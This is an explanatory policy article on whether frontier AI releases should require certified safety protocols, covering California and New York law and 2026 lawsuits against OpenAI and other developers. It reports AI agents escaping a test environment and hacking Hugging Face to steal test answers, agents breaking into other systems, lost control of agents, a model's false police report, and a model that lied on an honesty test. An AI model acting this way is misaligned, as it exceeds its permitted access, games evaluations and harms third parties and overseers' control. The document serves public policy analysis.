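# Should a frontier AI model's release require a certified safety protocol, and who should certify it?

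## What it means to make release depend on a certified safety protocol

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. In the United States, the company that trains such a model decides when it is safe enough to release. The company may have a written safety plan, as California law requires of the largest companies, but no official or outside auditor has to approve the plan before customers get access. In 2026, state attorneys general, campaign groups, legislators and some AI companies proposed letting a court, a government agency or an accredited auditor hold back a model until someone other than its developer had found the safeguards adequate.

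### The terms

Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have mostly used computing power as a stand-in. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "foundation models" (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) counts towards the total. Claude Mythos 5, launched by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, is a frontier model in the sense used here.

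Release means making a model available outside the company that built it, and the forms of release differ in how much control the developer keeps. Mythos 5 had a limited release, to vetted partners only, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's briefing *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). On the same day, Anthropic gave a public release to Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters adjusted in training, and anyone can download, run and alter the model. Meta released its Llama models this way.

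SB 53 uses the word "deploy" for release, and its definition excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. Any certification scheme would need a similar exception, because giving a model to the certifier for testing would otherwise count as releasing it.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, for instance when engineers have an unreleased model write code for training its successor.

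A safety protocol is the developer's written plan of tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and responses. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the protocol requires stronger protection. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A higher threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards while the model is still in development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. Nine of the policies included conditions for halting a deployment. Under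 OpenAI's policy, OpenAI itself decides whether the safeguards suffice.

Certification is a formal finding, by someone other than the developer, that a safety protocol and its application to a given model meet a stated standard. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for an imaginary developer, includes a similar requirement. Before using a model internally that can do substantial AI research, the developer must prepare a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case must show that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration in AI capabilities. The company's governance board and a third-party organisation should then both approve it.

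### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The phrase "safety and security protocol" entered this debate through California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which the legislature passed in 2024. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer would have had to put such a protocol in place before it began training a large model. The protocol had to identify a testing procedure, describe when the developer would shut the model down, and state its requirements precisely enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed them. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm" such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

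Even this bill would not have required anyone's approval to release a model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations and guidance, but not individual models. Developers would have had up to 30 days after a model's first release or use to submit a signed statement of compliance to the attorney general.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, although smaller specialised models might be as dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public false assurance. He accepted the need for safety protocols, writing that they "must be adopted".

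SB 53 followed in 2025. In July its text still used the old phrase, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The enacted law keeps that wording but uses it to define a new term, "frontier AI framework". More importantly, SB 53 drops the earlier bill's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and the committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for the plans. The committee also proposed annual outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not require them.

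What SB 53 does require, in force since 1 January 2026, comes to four duties, and most of them fall on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million:

- **Write.** The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, among them capability thresholds, mitigations, the use of third-party assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use.
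- **Publish.** The framework goes on the company's website, and so does any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. With each new or substantially modified model, the company must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. The report is due before the release or at the same moment.
- **Follow.** The company must comply with its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so.
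- **Report.** Critical safety incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Summaries of the risks from internal use are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. "Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control.

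New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in a similar way. The version that passed in June 2025 required a safety and security protocol and barred deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the earlier article with one modelled on SB 53. The new article has the same "frontier AI framework" and no unreasonable-risk ban, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its incident reporting deadline, 72 hours, is shorter than SB 53's,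 and its maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

Sources differ on whether New York's attorney general can also seek injunctions, which are court orders that forbid or require conduct. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) lists them among the remedies, but the amending bill's section on violations provides only for civil penalties. The difference matters a great deal to anyone hoping to use the Act to stop a release.

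Gluck also points out that neither law mandates specific tests. A developer could publish a framework with high thresholds and weak safeguards, follow it exactly, and break neither law. Developers can be penalized for a missing or incomplete document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a broken commitment. Neither law requires an official to read the framework and find it adequate.

### Publishing, auditing, certifying and licensing

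Publishing the safety plan lets journalists, investors and prosecutors hold the company to it, but leaves whoever reads the plan to judge how good it is.

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what it promised, so a company can pass even if its safety plan is weak. In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, a bill that would require outside auditors to do this kind of audit.

Certification is a judgement on the plan itself and on how it works for a particular model, so it needs a standard that the developer did not write. In practice, auditing can overlap with certification. SB 1047's annual auditor would have checked compliance with the bill's duties, including the duty to have a protocol whose protections amounted to reasonable care. The auditor probably could not have confirmed that without forming some view of whether the protections were adequate. The bill even used the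 word "certifying" for the lead auditor's approval of the results. But the lead auditor would have been signing an annual report on the developer, and a model's release would not have depended on it.

A licence is granted to a company and a certificate to a model, roughly like a driving licence and a car's roadworthiness test. A licensed developer might still need a certificate for each model, and a scheme could certify models without licensing anybody. The RAISE Act has a provision that requires large frontier developers to register, but it does not create a licence. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. The section gives the department no grounds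 to reject a company for weak safeguards.

### Approval before release, or a power to stop it

A proposal can require approval before release or give an authority the power to block a release. The plainest way to tell which it does, whatever the proposal calls itself, is to check what happens if the authority does nothing. If a developer finishes a model and the authority takes no action for six months, the model is still inside the company under pre-release approval, whereas customers have had it for six months under a power to block.

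Who bears the burden of proof usually depends on whether release is allowed by default. If release needs approval, the developer has to satisfy the certifier and can't release the model while doubts remain. If release is allowed unless an authority intervenes, the authority must show grounds for blocking it, and unresolved doubt is not enough. SB 1047 took the second approach. The attorney general could have sued for an injunction but, as the plaintiff, would have had to prove a violation, for example that a release carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

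The federal government used a blocking power in June 2026. Three days after launching Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic said the government had issued an export-control directive requiring it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply, and it disputed the basis for the order. The launch had not required government approval, so the models stayed available until an official acted. An executive order earlier that month had provided for a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models before release. Faegre Drinker describes this as voluntary, so the framework doesn't require developers to get approval or allow the government to block a release, though it could give officials earlier warning.

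An authority with the power to block a model's release also needs advance notice of it. If a developer can publish its transparency report at the moment of release, as SB 53 allows, the authority may not learn of the model until it is released, when it can only order a recall.

A law can also set the default and the burden of proof separately. SB 53 shifts the burden in its rules on whistleblower retaliation. Once an employee shows that protected activity contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. A law on releases could likewise leave it to the attorney general to start a case but require the developer to prove safety. Conversely, an approval scheme could treat a model as approved if the certifier doesn't respond by a deadline. The developer would still have to persuade a certifier who reviewed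 the model in time, but an understaffed certifier would let everything through. A court could also turn a blocking power into an approval requirement through the terms of its order. One family suing OpenAI in 2026 seeks such an order, an injunction that would keep the company's health service offline until an independent third party has evaluated it.

### Three hard examples

A small update to a certified model can change what the certifier examined, perhaps a great deal, with almost no computation. For example, the developer might leave the weights alone but give the model a tool for running programs on a user's computer. SB 1047 required the safety protocol to cover the risks of "post-training modifications", which included adding tools and removing safeguards. But an altered model counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than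 $10 million. SB 53 requires a fresh transparency report for a "substantially modified version", and the developer's own framework describes how the company decides what is substantial. That is tolerable when a substantial change only requires another report, but if it required a new application for approval, the applicant would be deciding when it needed permission. A certifier could instead approve a range of changes in advance, together with the tests that each must pass, though it would then be vouching for some versions that nobody outside the company had examined.

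A condition on release never applies to a model that stays inside the company. Earlier drafts would have covered such a model. SB 1047's prohibition covered most internal use, and New York's S. 6953-A defined "deploy" to include using a model. The current laws limit "deploy" to third parties and handle internal use through the framework and the periodic summaries. METR's template lists safeguards for internal and external deployment separately, and it places the third party's approval at the internal stage because a model that can sabotage its developer's security or research can do so before any customer sees it. The June directive also applied inside the company, covering Anthropic's own foreign employees. A certificate meant to address that kind of risk has to be a condition of use, not only of release.

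Neither type of rule can do much once a model's weights are public. SB 1047's "full shutdown" covered only models and copies "controlled by a developer", and no order to the developer can delete files from other people's computers. Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5 because it held the weights. A court could still stop the original developer from offering an open-weight model as a service or publishing the next version. But it would have trouble finding everyone who had fine-tuned the safeguards away, and under SB 1047 a person who did so cheaply would not have counted as a developer. A power to block open weights is therefore useful only if the authority uses it before publication, which requires advance notice. METR's template avoids the problem by ruling out open weights for any model that gives non-experts substantial help towards chemical or biological weapons.

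## The lawsuits that ask judges to set this condition

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, so plaintiffs who wanted that requirement in 2026 sued under older law. Most relied on state consumer-protection statutes, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices and let an attorney general ask a judge for an injunction. They also alleged public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. Between June and November, ten states and a group of four nonprofits filed eleven suits on these grounds. OpenAI is a defendant in all eleven, and the nonprofits also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business.

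When these plaintiffs ask for limits on new models, they mostly want the limits to apply during development and testing, before release. In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an isolated test environment at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the two models involved was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A condition that applied only at release would not have covered that test.

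### An early attempt in Hawaii

The idea of asking a judge to hold back a model predates the Hugging Face attack. In 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara who lives in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in federal court after spending two years trying to persuade state legislators to create an Office of AI Safety. He explained in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he wanted a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency court order, to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company demonstrated adequate safety measures. He claimed that the products were defective and negligently designed, that OpenAI had failed to warn of known risks, and that deploying the products was a public nuisance.

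Hunt took most of his standard from OpenAI's promises. He wanted the company to restore its commitment to spend 20 percent of its resources on alignment and safety research (work on making AI systems act as people intend), apply the safety framework in its essay "Planning for AGI and Beyond," and restore "meaningful oversight" in its governance. He also wanted protocols to protect Hawaii's cultural and natural resources and safeguards against election manipulation.

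A judge could check the 20 percent using the company's records. Deciding whether oversight was meaningful, or whether election safeguards were good enough, would take judgement. Hunt did not propose an outside assessor, so the court itself would have had to decide when OpenAI had done enough.

OpenAI first responded that the court should dismiss the case because regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. Hunt replied in his essay that neither had done anything to regulate AI. In 2026, OpenAI's spokesman gave the states a milder version of this argument, saying the company would rather work with governments on rules for the whole industry.

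### Florida's request for third-party approval

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the *Complaint* (2026) on 1 June in the circuit court for Highlands County, against five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The ten counts include violations of the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The suit was mainly about ChatGPT's effect on children and its alleged role in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

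On 28 September Uthmeier asked the judge for a temporary injunction that would apply while the case ran. Five of his six requests concern ChatGPT as a product. OpenAI would have to stop offering it to minors in Florida, collecting young children's data without safeguards, calling it safe and accurate, giving it human attributes, and letting it prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

The remaining request comes closer to certification than anything else the states have asked for. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) describes it as a ban on developing any AI models "without independent third-party guardrails and approval". This is an approval requirement, because OpenAI could not go ahead if the third party never answered. It applies to development, so it would take effect well before release.

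The judge would have to fill in much of the request. As WLRN lists it, the request doesn't name the third party or set a standard for the guardrails. It's also unclear whether the third party would approve a safety plan, a training run or a finished model. The request covers "any" model, which could include a small one that transcribes speech, whereas SB 53 applies only above a threshold of computing power. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) lists "new" models instead, which leaves it unclear whether an update to an existing model counts.

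Uthmeier described the request more loosely in a video the same day. He called for no new development "without independent safety guardrails" and did not mention approval (WUSF, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). An order in those words would be much weaker, because OpenAI could comply by installing an outside firm's monitoring tools without giving the firm any power to block development.

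Much of Uthmeier's evidence comes from people at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, wrote that month that he did not think the company was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that companies should not train models unless they could make "an extremely strong case" for keeping them under human control. Altman's test comes close to requiring a safety case, but the words Uthmeier quoted do not specify who must be convinced. Uthmeier argued that OpenAI's leaders had in effect asked the government to restrain them, and he invited the defendants to agree to his order.

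OpenAI did not take up the invitation. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had already paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that it did so after an agent got through a gap in the network controls around its training environment and reached a public chatbot. Pusateri said training would resume only when the company was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that any policy should cover the whole industry. By then both sides accepted that some training should stop for a while, but they disagreed about whether OpenAI or somebody outside it should decide when to start again.

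Even if Uthmeier wins the order, it may not stop OpenAI from training models outside Florida. The state law he relies on provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that one would have any force beyond Florida. If it had none, the judge might only be able to keep a new model from customers in Florida, and Uthmeier's condition on development would in practice be a condition on release in one state.

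OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court. The motion for an injunction was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

### Eight states and self-improving models

Other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI before suing. In August, a coalition of 15 states led by Brenna Bird of Iowa sent a letter telling the company to stop the kind of tests that had led to the Hugging Face attack until it showed that it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way". The coalition also demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and protect whistleblowers, according to the Iowa Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*. The letter could not compel OpenAI to comply, and on 14 October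 five of those states (Iowa, Idaho, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska) sued, together with Arizona, Arkansas and West Virginia.

Each of the eight states sued in its own courts under its own laws. Nebraska, for example, relied on its Consumer Protection Act and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. All eight allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). The states also allege public nuisance.

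The attorneys general said they could not wait for Congress. Kris Kobach of Kansas said members had introduced more than 150 AI bills, but most had not even had a committee vote (HPPR, *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts*, 2026). JB McCuskey of West Virginia said at the same event that the suits were not meant to impede the technology.

The states want civil penalties, clearer warnings and an end to claims they call deceptive, and some want OpenAI to delete data it collected from minors. Two other requests would limit what OpenAI can build or test.

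The broader request covers self-improving models, meaning AI that does the research or engineering behind more capable AI. Hindustan Times describes the order sought as a ban on developing such models unless OpenAI "can ensure" that they are aligned with human values, while Free Press Journal uses "can show". The difference matters because OpenAI could claim to have ensured alignment without convincing anyone, but to show it, the company would have to persuade somebody, presumably the judge. Under either wording, a judge would also need to specify how much of the work on its successor a model may do before the ban applies. Defining "aligned with human values" would be harder still, since there is no accepted test for it and people disagree about the values.

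Arkansas makes the narrower request, asking the court to halt "testing of advanced AI models until adequate safeguards are implemented", according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. OpenAI could plausibly meet this condition by building better-isolated test environments and presenting them to the court. But a ban on testing might also stop the tests that show whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards work. The judge would probably have to exempt some safety tests, or OpenAI would struggle to produce the evidence needed to lift the order.

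The accounts of these requests mention no outside reviewer, so a judge would decide whether OpenAI had done enough. The eight suits are in eight court systems, so eight judges could each have to decide this, and they might disagree on what "adequate" means.

OpenAI answered that it had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). It again offered to work with states on industry-wide policies. On 17 November, the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) still counted at least eight states suing over the chatbot.

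### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

Four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) asked for much more on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they request a court order under a California statute that forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance, through both past incidents and the harm that could follow.

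The plaintiffs sued five companies at once, which partly answers OpenAI's objection that rules should not single it out. They cite incidents at more than one of the companies, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. An order against all five would still not cover developers the plaintiffs did not sue, some of which are abroad.

The plaintiffs want the judge to bar the companies from further developing their most advanced models. Atkins (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*, describes this as a freeze. The freeze does not appear to require the companies to withdraw the chatbots they already offer.

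The plaintiffs' argument supports a freeze more than it supports certification. They say the companies do not fully understand their systems, have no realistic plan to prevent harm, and know of no reliable way to control what they build. If all of that is true, an honest auditor could not certify a frontier model, because the safeguards to be certified do not exist. Certification would have to wait for a scientific advance, and nobody can predict when that will come.

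But somebody would eventually have to decide whether such an advance had happened. HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* describes the halt as lasting "long enough for safety measures to catch up", but it is a digest compiled partly by AI from other outlets' reports, so it is weak evidence of what the plaintiffs asked for. Still, companies can generally ask a court to change or lift an injunction when the facts change, so the question could come up even if the order didn't mention it. The judge would then have to assess the new safeguards with no standard or certifier named in advance.

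Like Uthmeier, the nonprofits rely on the defendants' own warnings, some of which are better evidence than others. They quote a filing that Anthropic made two days earlier for its planned sale of shares, in which the company told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A company has good reason to word such a filing carefully. The nonprofits also quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Hunt quoted the same remark in his Hawaii essay and conceded that Altman was probably joking.

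When the nonprofits filed, Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times.

### California's suit over how OpenAI tests its models

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court four days later, on 16 November. His suit also relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, but it is mostly about testing. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops models and let its agents get into other organisations' systems without permission. He says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

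Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to install monitoring systems and use secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, but the total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements separately. For a company of OpenAI's size, the changes to its testing could matter more than the fine.

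Under those changes, OpenAI could start a new training run or release a new model the day after the order without anyone's approval, provided that it monitored its agents and kept its test environments secure. If Bonta thought it had failed to do so, he would have to go back to the judge. A company can meet this condition, and competent engineers can at least check whether a test environment is sealed off from the internet. The condition would also apply to models that the company never releases. But a model could be tested in a perfectly secure environment and still be dangerous when customers use it.

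Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Any certifier would need those answers too, and a voluntary reviewer would have less power than a state attorney general to get them.

Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke California law or created a nuisance.

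### How close the requests come to certification

A court order requiring a certified safety protocol before a model's release would need to identify the written protocol, the standard it must meet, and the certifier. It would also have to forbid the company from releasing the model until the certifier approved the protocol.

Florida's request comes closest. It includes the ban and calls for approval by an independent third party, but as reported, it has no written plan or standard. It also isn't literally a "court-certified safety protocol", because the third party, not the judge, would assess the safeguards, and the court would enforce the requirement. The judge therefore wouldn't have to evaluate tests for, say, help with biological weapons. But if the order let OpenAI choose its own reviewer, it could pick a lenient one, so the judge would still need to decide who was qualified and what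 they had to check.

A judge could easily supply the missing plan. SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a safety framework, and the judge could direct the third party to assess that framework and how the company applies it to each new model. Supplying the standard would be much harder, because SB 53 doesn't contain one. In his Hawaii suit, by contrast, Hunt could cite written commitments as the measure of what OpenAI owed, but he had no one outside the court to determine whether the company had met them.

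Of the 2026 suits, only the family's suit over OpenAI's health service is directly about release to customers and also seeks an outside assessor. It concerns a single product, not a frontier model. The family asks for an evaluation rather than approval, so once the evaluation was finished, OpenAI might be free to put the service back online even if the evaluator found it unsafe, unless the order said otherwise.

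The table compares the requests. A "freeze" here means a ban with no stated way for the developer to end it.

| Suit | Freeze? | Condition the developer could meet | Certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt, Hawaii (2025) | No | Yes: carry out OpenAI's own safety commitments, plus some new safeguards | None proposed |
| Florida, motion of September 2026 | No | Yes: independent guardrails and approval before developing models | An independent third party, not named |
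| Eight states, on self-improving models | No, but close to one in practice | In principle: ensure or show that the models are aligned with human values | None reported |
| Arkansas, on testing | No | Yes: put adequate safeguards in place | None reported |
| Four nonprofits, against five developers | Yes | None clearly stated | None reported |
| California | No | Yes: monitor agents and secure the test environments | None reported |
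| Family's suit over OpenAI's health service | No | Yes: an outside evaluation before the service goes back online | An independent third party, not named |

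## The case for approval before release, and the objections to each step

A defender of approval before release has to establish five things:

1. Releasing a frontier model could cause severe harm that nobody can undo.
2. Society cannot leave developers to judge their own safeguards.
3. Making developers pay damages afterwards is not enough.
4. A certifier can tell adequate safeguards from inadequate ones.
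5. The harm avoided is worth more than the delay costs.

If any of these is false, the case for approval fails, although the others might still justify something milder, such as a compliance audit.

### Severe harm that nobody can undo

When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies going public usually list many risks, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such harm is. Tests of particular models are better evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. By 3 September it had concluded that GPT-6 Astra reached that level, according to Mint's *OpenAI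 pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to attack secure systems without human help.

A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published. Switching off a model doesn't reverse what people have already done with it. Someone who has used it to work out how to make a pathogen still has the instructions. For a model on the company's servers, the argument therefore depends on serious harm happening before the company notices.

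One objection is that today's models are not dangerous enough to require approval before release. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. But he also says the risk from current models is low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He worries about the much more capable systems that could emerge once AI helps build its successors. If he is right, holding back next month's model would do little to prevent human extinction.

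Approval might still be worthwhile for catastrophes short of extinction. SB 53's definition starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. There is also a practical reason to start early. CBS News reports that Anthropic told investors new models could arrive so quickly that it might not have time to evaluate and safeguard them. A certifier set up during such a rush would be even less prepared than the company.

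### The Hugging Face attack happened in testing

A more awkward objection is that the incident people cite most often in favour of outside control did not involve a release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the models broke out of a locked-down test environment and used a zero-day, a previously unknown software flaw, to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. METR investigated in August and thought the attack was mainly aimed at finding out how the scoring worked.

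About 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to International Business Times UK's report on California's complaint. OpenAI did not discover the attack until days later, according to the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and other plaintiffs. The company has since called the attack a "warning shot".

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several similar incidents, including OpenAI agents that broke into a nonpublic Australian government health portal and a Google model that hacked three companies during testing in May.

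A certificate required only for release would not have stopped the attack, because even the copy of GPT-5.6 Sol involved was not the version on sale and, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, had weaker safeguards. OpenAI has accepted that the danger begins before release. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the incident had made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards "across all stages of the training process".

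Supporters of approval could extend the requirement to internal deployment, so that a company would need a certificate before giving a capable model tools or a route to the internet. This could have covered the July test. But the certifier would have to assess a model that was still changing, and decide whether to allow the tests it needs for evidence.

Alternatively, they could keep the condition on release and let the certifier consider the developer's conduct during testing. A company that lost control of its agents might then lose months of sales. That risk would give it a reason to be careful, although the penalty would come too late to prevent the first accident. The certifier would also have to know about the accident. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the Hugging Face breach probably did not qualify as a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, in which case OpenAI had no duty to report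 it to the state.

Release does add a danger, because it gives the model to people who want to do harm, among others. Requiring a certified safety protocol before release is a reasonable protection against such people.

### Developers as judges of their own safeguards

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation, and then the company's leadership decides whether to release it. People who doubt this is good enough often point to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released on 5 February 2026.

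OpenAI treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity, a first for the company, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against misalignment, meaning here a model deceiving its developer, hiding its abilities or sabotaging research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the "High" rating required OpenAI to have these safeguards in place and that it did not. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the allegation five days after the launch. SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow its own framework, so a breach could have led to fines.

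OpenAI had set out its defence in the safety report published with the model, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when high cyber ability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy, but it also had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes. It monitored the model's use inside the company only after the fact, which it said would not have been adequate if the safeguards had been required.

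Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a more neutral post published on the forum LessWrong before the dispute, listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but qualified this with "probably". The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

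The allegation is unproven. Because the missing safeguards were for use inside OpenAI, the dispute is not evidence that customers got an unsafe model. It is better evidence of the problem with letting the developer decide. OpenAI found its own rule unclear, adopted the reading that allowed it to go ahead, and used indirect tests to conclude that the stricter requirement did not apply. It may have done this in good faith, but a certifier would at least have had to settle what the rule meant before the launch.

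Similar disputes followed. After the Hugging Face attack, Calvin and others argued that the unreleased model had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, agreed but conceded that the definition left room for doubt, as Nolan reported in July. In September the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not published the risk ratings for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that it had promised in a separate policy. OpenAI denied breaking the law, according to *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* in the Romanian outlet Capital.

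A developer can also change its rules. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said the original version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out the Midas Project's case against self-regulation.

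Her clearest example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its policy ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the policy, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test, and said the limit did not apply to a coding model.

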